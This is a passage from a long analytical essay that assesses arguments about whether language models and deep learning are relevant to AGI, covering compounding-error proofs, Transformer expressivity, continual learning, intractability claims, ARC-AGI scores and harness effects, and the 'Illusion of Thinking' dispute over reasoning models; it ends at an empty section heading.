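Byrnes thinks the main algorithms for AGI are still missing, and he bases this partly on how language models compute and learn, regardless of their test scores. Other critics argue from the structure of networks or the mathematics of learning. Unlike a failed test, which shows only what one program did on one occasion, a proof can cover programs that nobody has built yet. But it covers only programs that fit its premises, and many of the replies below point to a system that doesn't fit them.

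### Errors that compound

Language models are autoregressive: they build up a text token by token, as GPT-3 does. LeCun thinks this ruins long answers. LeCun (2024) put the argument on a slide for a talk at Harvard, under the statement that autoregressive models "are doomed". He used the same words at New York University in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. The argument has three premises:

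- At each token there is a probability e that the answer leaves the set of correct answers.
- This probability is the same at every position, and errors at different positions are independent.
- An answer that has left the set of correct answers never returns to it.

The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P = (1 − e)^n

If the error rate e is 1% per token, the probability P that a 500-token answer is correct is about 0.7%. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that this probability halves about every 70 tokens, or about every 700 tokens if e is 0.1%. Making errors ten times rarer therefore only makes the longest reliable answer ten times longer. LeCun accepted this consequence in a thread copied onto a Japanese page of notes, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*. He wrote that training can reduce e but cannot eliminate the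 problem, and that a solution would need models that are fluent without being autoregressive.

The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about the premises. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Fridman asked whether training might pull the text back towards the truth. Miranda models this possibility as a chain with two states, on track and off track. At each step, a model that is on track goes off track with probability e, and a model that is off track returns with probability r. After many steps, the probability of being on track settles at r/(e + r), which is about 91% if e = 0.01 and r = 0.1.

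Getting back on track does not remove the mistake. In a list of medicines and doses, one wrong dose matters however good the rest is. But a model writing a proof or a computer program can delete a bad step if something detects it. If a checker rejects 99 out of 100 bad steps and the model tries again each time, the rate of bad steps that survive falls from 1% to about 0.01%, and the chance of getting through 500 steps without one rises to about 95%. Miranda proposes measuring which formula better fits real systems that have such a checker, but his post gives no results.

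LeCun's formula also implies that a person who gets one step in a hundred wrong would almost never complete a 500-step calculation correctly if they could not go back and fix mistakes. The formula describes any process that never corrects itself, so it is a poor description of a language model that can reread its answer and try again.

In a more careful version of the argument, the longer a model writes, the further its text drifts from the kind of text it was trained on. A commenter under *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* accepted this but denied that the text must therefore become incoherent or false. For example, if two historians both write accurately but in different styles, one would be extremely unlikely to write a long chapter exactly as the other did, but there need not be anything wrong with the chapter.

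If LeCun's argument were sound, it would show that one way of generating text is insufficient for AGI. It would not apply to AlphaGo, which compares many continuations before choosing a move. It also would not count against deep learning in general, since LeCun's own alternative also consists of deep networks.

### What a Transformer can compute in one pass

A Transformer produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer handles every position in the text at once, which makes training fast on parallel chips. But a calculation may need more steps than there are layers, with each step depending on the one before.

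In 2023, the computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this limit precise by proving that TC0 circuits can simulate a single pass of a Transformer if the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. A TC0 circuit contains gates that turn on when enough of their inputs are on, and the number of successive gates does not increase with the input's length. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and you have to read a list of n swaps and say where the ball ends up. You can do this in n easy steps. Complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that no TC0 circuit of reasonable size can do it for every n. If they are right, no such Transformer can do it for every n in a single pass, whatever its weights.

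A critic could argue that general intelligence needs long chains of dependent steps, that a Transformer cannot perform them, and that a Transformer therefore cannot be generally intelligent. The second premise is true only of a single pass. A model that writes down the position of the ball after each swap has to do just one easy step per pass. In a later paper, on what researchers call chain of thought, Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much such writing adds:

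| Intermediate tokens, for an input of length n | What a Transformer can then solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Slightly more |
| About n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can solve in one reading, including the cups |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The last two results assume a small change in how the network rescales its numbers between layers.

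These results concern expressivity, meaning which computations some setting of the weights could perform. The negative result concerns inputs that grow without limit, so a network with 96 layers might still handle every list of swaps that anyone is likely to give it. The positive result shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training on text will find them or that the number of tokens required would be practical. It does refute the claim that a Transformer with room to write is in principle incapable of long reasoning.

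Even the limit on a single pass applies only to some deep networks. Recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one token to the next, can take more successive steps as the input gets longer. They are harder to train in parallel, which is one reason Transformers replaced them.

### Imitation and continual learning

Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that a network which learns by imitation and then has its weights frozen cannot keep building knowledge as a person does. His examples of "real" continual learning are the human brain, AlphaZero, and the deep Q-network of 2013, which learned to play Atari video games from reward. All three permanently change their weights (or connections, in the brain) as they gain experience, and can become experts without copying one. He distinguishes this from keeping track of information, arguing that no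 system of notes could replace the 20 years of learning that turn a 15-year-old into a world expert.

Byrnes imagines a Transformer that watches a deep Q-network learn the game Breakout over a million iterations and is trained to predict each of its moves. We then freeze the Transformer's weights and let it play. Would it keep improving over the next ten million moves, as the Q-network would, until it was playing in ways it had never seen? He thinks not, for these reasons:

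1. The Q-network improves by changing its weights millions of times, and later changes build on earlier ones.
2. The frozen Transformer can change only its activations, the temporary values it computes from the text or moves in front of it.
3. Those activations cannot in practice reproduce millions of dependent changes made by a different learning algorithm.

He grants that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power would succeed, because it could consider every possible algorithm, including the Q-network's own. He also grants that learning within a context can mimic a small number of weight changes. A future language model might therefore imitate what a group of brilliant people could work out in a minute, but not the new sciences they would create over a century of isolation.

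The third premise is the disputed one. A commenter under the essay replied that a language model can write notes to itself, and that the values it stores while reading them do much the same job as changed weights. Byrnes answered with another thought experiment, in which a model is trained on text with all linear algebra removed and then given a linear algebra textbook in its context. The book explains eigenvectors in terms of matrices, and matrices in terms of other things the model has never met. Byrnes thinks one pass has too few layers to work through all these ideas in order. The next pass starts again with the same weights, so he argues that the model's own notes will be as unintelligible to it as the textbook. He says a human student would succeed after some weeks because her brain changes while she reads.

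The commenter agreed that present models would fail this test but thought that future ones might pass, because reinforcement learning could train a model to write explanations that its own early layers can use quickly. He also thought that automating AI research might not need ideas as new as linear algebra once was, since the relevant fields already have well-developed concepts. He and Byrnes disagree about what training will find, and results on the expressivity of chain of thought do not settle that. Byrnes accepts that a language model could emulate any computer by writing out each step, but he denies that the model would understand what the emulated computer was doing, or that such emulation would happen in practice.

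Several readers cited experiments in which a frozen network seems to have learned how to learn by imitating another learner. Byrnes objects that such a network may only have learned its teacher's strategy. If you watch a friend take 20 attempts to beat an opponent in a video game, and you then beat it in two, you have learned how to beat that opponent. He suggests ending the training data while the teacher is still improving, then checking whether the student surpasses anything it saw. A reader who thought one of the experiments had passed this test later conceded that he had misread the graph. Another reader built a small recurrent network that imitated a standard rule for choosing among slot machines. Trained on runs of 50 rounds, it kept learning up to round 100. That rule does little more than keep count of past payouts, which is far simpler than inventing a science. But the result shows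 that a frozen network can imitate some learning rules beyond the length it was trained on, so Byrnes's premise has to depend on the size and complexity of what is imitated.

Better memory helps with part of the problem. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that memory files and long contexts will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, since newer models use them more successfully. It also reports that Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note that Claude ignored. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* is closer to Byrnes's view, suggesting that learning in context probably recombines representations the model already has, while changing the weights could form new ones.

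The most direct reply is to stop freezing the weights. Developers already train new models on material that includes the work of old ones, so a line of models can learn from experience even if no single model does. Doing this continuously is harder, because new training tends to overwrite what a network has already learned. Researchers first observed this "catastrophic forgetting" more than 35 years ago, and it still happens in large language models, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the news site Transformer. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) describes present systems as static after deployment and tries to change this by having a model learn from its own output. In February 2026 the company Sakana presented a network that turns a document directly into a small adjustment to a language model's weights. Byrnes doubts that such methods amount to real continual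 learning. He also believes that language models sealed off from outside help could not get useful new concepts into their own weights, but his essay doesn't argue for this.

Byrnes expects somebody to invent real continual learning eventually. He thinks it will look like "a bona fide learning algorithm written in PyTorch", the software most researchers use to build deep networks, and it might well use gradient descent. He also counts AlphaZero among the systems that already learn in the right way. His argument, if sound, shows that a frozen imitator is insufficient. It also counts against the weak version of the irrelevance claim, because AlphaZero, a close relative of AlphaGo, already does some of what he says an AGI must do. He warns readers not to conclude from the essay that language models are stupid or could never reach superintelligence.

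### A different kind of inference

Byrnes had reached a similar opinion of GPT-3 in 2020 by reasoning from how the brain works. His argument depends on generative models, which can produce examples of a thing. A generative model of the handwritten digit 7 can draw many different 7s. To recognise a digit, a program can keep ten models, one for each digit, and find which would be most likely to produce the image. An ordinary image classifier is instead trained to map the pixels directly to a digit.

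Byrnes proposed that the cortex contains a huge collection of generative models and searches for a combination that fits what a person sees or wants. The models for "purple" and "jar" combine easily, but those for "stationary" and "dancing" contradict each other. One advantage of this kind of search is that it can continue for as long as necessary, as when someone stares at a picture for a minute before noticing a camouflaged animal. Another is that it lets a person learn the easier half of a problem. For example, it is easier to predict what an arrangement of lenses will do than to go straight from a list of requirements to an arrangement that meets them.

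He guessed that GPT-3 had learned to approximate this search, but that its 96 layers covered only about the first tenth of a second of the search. If so, the model could not think harder about a difficult problem, as people can. He also expected it to need far more examples than a person to learn a new concept permanently, and he doubted that it could invent one.

The argument assumes that an AGI must use this kind of inference. Byrnes admitted that it "kind of feels that way" to him and that he might be anthropomorphising. Neuroscientists haven't settled whether the cortex works like this, and even if it does, another method might achieve the same results. The earlier reply also applies to the premise about limited thinking time. A reader pointed out that GPT-3 could solve some problems if prompted to talk them through. Byrnes agreed that this helped to some extent, but thought the model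 might use 30 layers just to understand what it had written, leaving too few to build on it.

Byrnes had also claimed that deep networks can do some kinds of information processing, such as tree search, only extremely inefficiently. Branwen replied that a network called TreeQN constructs and searches a tree as part of its ordinary computation. Byrnes withdrew the general claim and made the narrower claim that any particular design, such as a GPT-like Transformer, can do some things only very inefficiently. That seems true, but it leaves open whether some other deep network could do them efficiently.

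The revised argument could support the half of the weak version about GPT-3, although Byrnes thought GPT-3 was approximating what the cortex does. It cannot support the middle version, because Byrnes expected an AGI to use something like gradient descent. When a reader asked whether the generative models might be deep networks, he said they probably would be.

### Is learning from human data intractable?

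The arguments so far concern particular kinds of network. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues offer a proof that would apply to any method of learning from data. They imagine an engineer who can collect as many examples as she likes of how people behave in different situations. She wants a program of limited length that behaves appropriately in new situations, and will accept one that does only somewhat better than chance.

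The proof shows that any efficient general method for the engineer's task could also be used to tell, given a source of examples, whether some short program fits them perfectly or no short program does better than chance. One would run the method and check whether the resulting program beats chance. But this problem was already known to be NP-hard (under a kind of reduction that allows random choices), so most computer scientists believe that no efficient method can solve every case. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that making human-like AI by learning from data is intractable, and that whatever engineers produce in the near future will at best be a decoy.

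The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy objected later the same year that the proof only rules out an efficient method that works for every possible source of examples, while an engineer needs one that works for human behaviour. A problem can be intractable in general but easy in the cases people care about. Guerzhoy argues that repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" precisely enough to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. It would also require accounting for the biases of actual learning systems, which find some patterns much more easily than others.

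This objection seems to me decisive against the proof as a claim about AGI, though not against the theorem. Language models already predict human writing far better than chance, so at least that part of human behaviour isn't one of the hard cases. A repaired proof would show that learning from examples alone is insufficient, whether or not the learner is a deep network. An AGI built in some other way could still contain deep networks.

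### The claim that no computer could have general intelligence

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith go further and deny that there is an AGI algorithm to find. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate and defend the argument of their 2022 book:

1. A computer can reproduce the behaviour of a system only if people can obtain an adequate mathematical model of it, either by writing one or by training one.
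2. Human intelligence is the behaviour of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
3. Nobody can obtain an adequate model of the whole behaviour of such a system.
4. So no computer will ever have general intelligence.

Their case for the third premise relies on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over all possible runs. They take an example of a non-ergodic process from Ole Peters's work on economics. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average wealth over all players grows by 5% a round, but a typical player loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the average wealth is about 130 times the original stake, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has about 0.5% of the stake left.

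A trained network's past error reliably predicts its future error only if future data come from the same distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith hold that people and their surroundings constantly produce situations outside any earlier distribution, so good performance in training does not guarantee good performance later.

But the gamble is easy to model, and a person who understands it can bet only a quarter of their wealth each round, which makes a typical player's wealth grow by about 0.6% a round. Landgrebe and Smith accept that this simple case is regular but say that real complex systems are different. Non-ergodicity alone therefore does not make a process impossible to model, and the third premise depends on their wider view of complexity. Lacking a guarantee of success also does not make failure certain, since people have no guarantee either when they meet something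 new.

Landgrebe and Smith agree that people cope. They say the brain can respond adequately to such processes without any preparation, and that this is what intelligence is. They are also strict materialists, so on their own view a physical mechanism has this ability. They therefore need to explain why nobody could build another one. The usual argument that somebody could is that brains obey the laws of physics and that a powerful enough computer can simulate any physical system. They give three answers to it:

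- Nobody has proved that computers can simulate every physical system.
- A simulation would need the equations and exact starting state of about 10^26 interacting particles, along with the brain's surroundings, and nobody could obtain these.
- Even a perfect simulation of one brain would follow only one course of events, and would not be able to predict an open environment.

The second answer is a good reason not to expect anyone to copy a brain particle by particle, but it doesn't show that an engineer would have to. An artificial heart pumps blood without a model of every molecule in a natural one. Landgrebe and Smith would reply that intelligence depends on the whole system, since even partial disturbances such as intoxication impair it. But that shows only that brains are easy to disturb. The third answer sets too high a standard, because Einstein couldn't predict an open environment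 either. The simulated Einstein in Aaronson's example would only need to respond to events as well as the real one did.

If the argument were sound, all three versions of the claim would be trivially true in the shared-algorithm sense, because no system, whether a pocket calculator or GPT-3, can share an algorithm with something that cannot exist. The argument would give no reason to prefer neuroscience, or any other approach, over deep learning. Present systems would also remain as useful as they are now, and Landgrebe and Smith call language models very effective in software engineering when people carefully review the output. They also criticise the tests that developers use to show progress, but they say that bad tests do not prove AGI impossible.

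### What theory can show

Theory cannot prove that deep learning will succeed either. Optimists sometimes cite the universal approximation theorems, which show that a wide enough network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as we like. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorems do not show that training will find the right weights, that real environments have no fixed bounds, and that there may be no stable function to approximate. The first point is correct, and it also applies to the results on chain of thought. The other two depend partly on Landgrebe and Smith's view of complex systems, but they are fair warnings against treating intelligence as a single fixed function from inputs to outputs.

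To establish the middle version in the shared-algorithm sense, a theoretical argument would have to identify a property that every deep network has and that no part of an AGI could have. LeCun's formula, the limit on a single pass and Byrnes's argument about frozen weights all rely on properties that engineers can remove without giving up deep learning, by adding a checker, letting the model write out its steps or giving it a recurrent state, and continuing to train it during use. The arguments of van Rooij and colleagues and of Landgrebe and Smith apply to every deep network, but they also apply to many other systems, so they do not show that deep learning in particular is irrelevant.

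Some authors criticize deep networks as a family. Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, surveys game-playing programs, image generators and chat assistants, and argues that the limits of neural networks make them "poor candidates" for AGI. His requirements for an AGI include adapting to new situations and remembering past problems well enough not to repeat mistakes. If he is right, he has established only the insufficiency claim. Showing that an AGI would contain no deep network would require knowing much more about how an AGI works than anyone does now.

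Researchers can also use theory to choose experiments. LeCun's formula predicts how fast success should fall as answers get longer, and Byrnes predicts that a frozen student will not go on to surpass a teacher that was still improving when the training data ended. Byrnes's prediction about linear algebra would be expensive to test, because it would require training a large model from scratch on text with the whole subject removed, which he says nobody has done.

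## Experiments on language models since GPT-3

Byrnes's linear algebra experiment would require training a large model from scratch. Most experiments on language models are cheaper because researchers give problems to a model that is already trained and count the right answers. Interpreting those answers is harder. The model may have worked out an answer, or its training text may have included something very similar, and software that engineers wrote around the model may have helped.

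### Next-token training and scaling laws

Written out in full, the error that OpenAI trained GPT-3 to reduce is

L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1); θ)

Here T is the number of tokens in the training text, x_t is the token at position t, and p is the network's probability for it, as before. Perplexity is e raised to the power L. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the average uncertainty of a choice among 20 equally likely words. Brown and colleagues measured a perplexity of 20.5 on the Penn Tree Bank, a collection of text that predates the modern internet. The best earlier model tested without extra training had scored 35.8.

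Four months before GPT-3, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported that the loss on new text falls along a smooth curve as developers increase the number of parameters, the amount of data or the computation. If X stands for any of these, and the others are not holding the model back, then

L(X) = (X₀/X)^α

where X₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to the measurements. Later work usually adds a constant ε to the right-hand side, as *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) explains, because this fits better. The constant is the loss that would remain however large X became.

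The exponent α is small, roughly 0.05 for computation. At that value, ten times as much computation removes only about 11% of the loss above the floor, and halving that excess takes about a million times as much. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the law as a local fit to the data, with a slope that differs from one range to another and no proof that it must continue.

Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and found that the curve relating loss to computation held for another hundredfold increase in computation with only small deviations. This was good evidence that bigger models would predict text better, but it didn't show which abilities a model with a given loss would have.

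### What the few-shot experiments measured

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 under three conditions. The model received an instruction alone (zero-shot), an instruction and one worked example (one-shot), or as many examples as would fit in its 2,048-token context, usually 10 to 100 (few-shot). On LAMBADA, which requires predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% zero-shot and 86.4% few-shot, compared with the previous record of 68.0%.

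The arithmetic results are more useful for judging whether GPT-3 had learned a procedure. With examples in the prompt, it added two-digit numbers correctly 100% of the time, three-digit numbers 80.2%, four-digit numbers about 25% and five-digit numbers about 10%. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the three-digit problems and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that GPT-3 was making mistakes in calculation more than in recall.

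GPT-3's success rate of 80.2% on three-digit sums implies about 93% accuracy per column if it was adding column by column with occasional slips. It should then have got 69% of the five-digit sums right, but it succeeded much less often than that, so it cannot simply have been adding this way. Whatever it had learned for short numbers worked badly on longer ones, perhaps partly because its tokenizer split long numbers into irregular pieces.

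Brown and colleagues also tested tasks that were unlikely to occur in ordinary text. In one, GPT-3 had to recover a word that had random symbols inserted between its letters. It succeeded 8% of the time with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with many. It could almost never reverse a word's letters. Given a definition of "screeg" as swinging a sword at something, it wrote a sentence in which two people "screeghed" at each other.

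Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned these tasks from the prompt or recognised tasks it had already learned in training. The symbol-removal result favours learning from the prompt, but removing symbols differs only slightly from skills that a model of English needs anyway. The experiments supported Branwen's view that general procedures can arise from prediction, though the procedures they revealed were short and unreliable.

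### What developers added

GPT-3's successors still begin by predicting text. By 2026 developers had added the following:

| Addition | How it works | Where the change is |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People compare answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and training rewards answers that this network rates highly | The model's weights |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | The model attempts a mathematical or programming problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely | The model's weights |
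| Long reasoning | The model writes up to many thousands of tokens of working before it answers | Weights, and computation during use |
| Tools | Software runs code, searches the web or operates a computer at the model's request, then returns the result | Surrounding software, and training in its use |
| Memory | Software saves notes or past reasoning and returns them to the model later | Mostly surrounding software |

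OpenAI's o1 made long reasoning prominent in 2024. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) credits DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights are public, with showing that rewards for checkable answers could produce similar performance.

Language models trained on checkable tasks are still "systems like GPT-3" if the phrase means large networks that learn first from text and produce their output token by token. They are not if it means networks that only imitate text, because training on checkable tasks rewards results, as AlphaGo's self-play did. Sutton's complaint that language models do not learn from the consequences of their actions applies less well to a model whose training reinforced what worked in millions of its own attempts at problems. It still applies once the developers release the model and stop changing its weights.

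A defender of the weak version can choose the narrower meaning, but then the claim is about a kind of system that the leading laboratories no longer build on its own. Counting the newer models as "like GPT-3" only when they fail a test would also be inconsistent.

### Separating problem-solving from recall

Language models' scores on public tests can rise because the answers have spread across the web. Shojaee and colleagues found signs of this in the AIME, a yearly mathematics competition for American school students. Models scored lower on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 problems, which had had more time to enter the training data, even though human contestants found the 2025 problems easier.

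The computer scientist François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to make recall less useful. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the input grid into the output grid in every pair. For example, every output might be a copy of the input with the largest shape recoloured red. The solver then sees a new input and must produce the whole output grid correctly. The tasks require only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as the ideas of objects, numbers and symmetry. Each task has its own rule, so a memorised answer to one should not help with another, and the organisers keep the tasks used for scoring off the public web.

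OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, and the company's later model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026. Alberto remarked in the commentary *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that ARC-AGI-2 had seemed far harder than ARC-AGI-1 only a year and a half before, and that the charts for the two now looked the same.

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions. The player sees a grid and has to discover the rules and the aim by trying actions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no preparation had solved all 135 games, while the best model scored 0.37%. After the foundation rescored the results in April, the best model score was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

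These percentages are not shares of games solved. For each level, the score is

score = min(1, (h/a)²)

where h is the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time human players and a is the number taken by the model. A model that needs ten times as many actions as this person gets 1% for the level. Later levels count for more.

Alberto takes GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% to mean that it solved fewer than one game in ten. A model could get the same score by finishing every level with about 3.6 times as many actions as the human player. But the leading models were also getting stuck. No leading model on the official list had got past the first level of one game described in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

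GPT-5.6 Sol's predecessor had scored 0.43% three months earlier. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, reached 62.7% on 3 September with the foundation's standard software. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down the mechanics of a game as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the position and planning moves, which is hard to explain as recall of stored answers.

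Opus 5's improvement on ARC-AGI-3 is easier to explain as practice with similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, and could have trained it on puzzles of the same type without using any of the test tasks. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it did on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

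A high score after practice is weaker evidence of how a model handles unfamiliar problems in general than the same score without practice, and no outsider can measure how much practice a company's model has had. Such results are still some evidence, because people also get better at puzzles by doing them, and a person who has played many games still has to work out the next one.

### The network or the software around it?

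GPT-6 Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3 with the same weights, and the second is 99.9%. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that sends the game to the model, passes on the model's moves and controls how much of its earlier work the model can use.

The Standard harness lets a model keep notes during a game. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests, and condenses the record when it grows too long. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the Standard harness. On the combinations of game and reasoning setting that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

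Similar settings helped GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the official 7.8% with 38.3% in OpenAI's own run. Putting the figures together gives a rough way to compare the effect of the network with that of the software:

| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning kept and long records condensed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's run) |
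| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Replacing Sol with Astra adds 55 points in the first column and 62 in the second. Changing the harness adds about 31 points for Sol and 37 for Astra. On these numbers, the newer network accounts for more of the rise than the harness does, though both matter a lot. The widely repeated comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% combines both changes. The table is only rough, because the 38.3% does not come from ARC Prize. OpenAI also describes its gain as a tripling, which suggests that its own starting figure was higher than 7.8%.

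There may be no exact way to divide the credit between Astra's network and the software, because the network has to reason well and the software has to keep that reasoning for the next move. A person who forgot every thought after each move in a long game would probably play badly too. The Standard harness could therefore understate what the network can do, but a memory system written by engineers also helped produce the 99.9%.

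Chollet accepts general settings that were available to every customer and that nobody developed for the test, but he rejects harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. In an experiment with Duke University, people who hand-crafted a harness for one game supplied much of the solution themselves. Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game, then 0% on an unfamiliar one. The developers of Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, claim that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with their harness, compared with 30.16% officially, but they were testing their own product.

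Such systems resemble AlphaGo, which combined learned networks with hand-written search. If an AGI turned out to be a language model with a good memory system, its algorithm would include both, and the network would still run a large part of it.

On 28 October 2026 the news site EconoTimes still gave the same two scores and noted that OpenAI had reported no result for Astra on GDPval, a test based on the work of various professions. OpenAI's definition of AGI refers to economically valuable work, so Astra's nearly perfect play on ARC-AGI-3 does not show whether it meets that definition.

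### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 Shojaee and five colleagues at Apple published what became the best-known negative result about reasoning models, language models that write long working before they answer. They used puzzles that become longer without any change in the rules:

- Tower of Hanoi requires moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks it takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.
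- Checker Jumping requires swapping two rows of counters by sliding and jumping. With n counters on each side it takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing requires taking actors and their agents over a river in a small boat, without leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
- Blocks World requires rearranging stacks of blocks.

For most experiments, Shojaee and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models, with and without long reasoning. They allowed up to 64,000 tokens, analysed 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and checked every move with a simulator. The models without long reasoning did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, but long reasoning helped on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, which depended on the puzzle and the model, accuracy fell to nearly zero with or without long reasoning. Near that size, the reasoning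 models also began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. The models failed at about the same size even when the prompt included the solution algorithm. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general methods for solving problems.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, attributed the failures to the tests. Its strongest point was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so Apple had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short on purpose, and quoted one that had stopped to avoid making its list too long. At about ten tokens a move, 64,000 tokens are enough to list the Tower of Hanoi moves for 12 disks but not 13. Several models usually wrote a correct program when asked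 for one that prints the moves for 15 disks, though Lawsen acknowledged that he had run too few trials for reliable statistics.

Shojaee and colleagues then revised their paper. They removed the River Crossing cases with six or more pairs and the Hanoi cases with more than 12 disks, but kept their conclusion. The models had started failing at seven or eight disks, while still far below the token limit. With eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first illegal move typically came after about 40. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed River Crossing with just three pairs, which takes 11 moves. DeepSeek-R1 did no better when it was made to always choose its most likely token, a change meant to remove random slips. In response to the program-writing test, Shojaee and colleagues said that a student who uses software to do an integral has not shown that she can integrate.

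In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) at the Spanish National Research Council repeated parts of the study with a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so the token limit didn't matter. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies took turns, they struggled from four disks onwards and often went back and forth between the same positions without making an illegal move.

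On River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini solved cases with up to 100 pairs and a boat that held four people. This is less impressive than it sounds, because two pairs can cross and one can return, over and over. Gemini also had little trouble with a boat for two, the setting in which Claude had failed. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where there are few safe moves.

The replication supports Lawsen on River Crossing and Apple on Hanoi, but it does not explain why models fail at Hanoi. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) proposes that the cause is a buildup of small random errors rather than a failure of reasoning. It gave models an explicit rule for finding the next disk to move from the binary form of the move number, then asked for the first c moves with ten disks. Accuracy again collapsed as c grew, and the curve fitted a formula that assumes this buildup.

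Such errors can produce a sudden collapse. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will solve five disks 73% of the time, seven disks 28% and nine disks less than 1%, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle and again found sharp falls. The paper takes an abrupt fall as a sign of pattern-matching, since genuine reasoning should get worse gradually. But it also gives the formula for accumulating errors, which predicts an abrupt fall in Hanoi even for a solver that always uses the right method, so such a fall does not by itself show pattern-matching.

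Apple's results don't fit a constant error rate, though. If Claude made a mistake about every 40 moves, as it did with eight disks, it would solve five disks only about 46% of the time, but Shojaee and colleagues found that it almost always did. So the chance of a mistake per move must have risen with the number of disks, perhaps because there was more to keep track of. Claude also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. Accumulating errors probably explain much of the failure on larger puzzles, but the models of 2025 also followed the rules less reliably as the puzzles grew.

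*LEAD* (2026) asked language models for each move together with the position it produces, to distinguish choosing a wrong move from recording a right move wrongly. The distinction matters because someone who knows the method but loses their place needs paper or a checker, while someone who doesn't know the method needs to learn it.

Even if Apple's reading is right, the result would show only that some models of early 2025 could not carry out long exact procedures unaided, not that language models are irrelevant to AGI. People can't do that very well either, and they compensate by checking their work or writing programs, as the models did in Lawsen's trials. The study is good evidence for the insufficiency claim about the models it tested, but many readers drew a much broader conclusion from it.

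### Longer tasks and learning on the job

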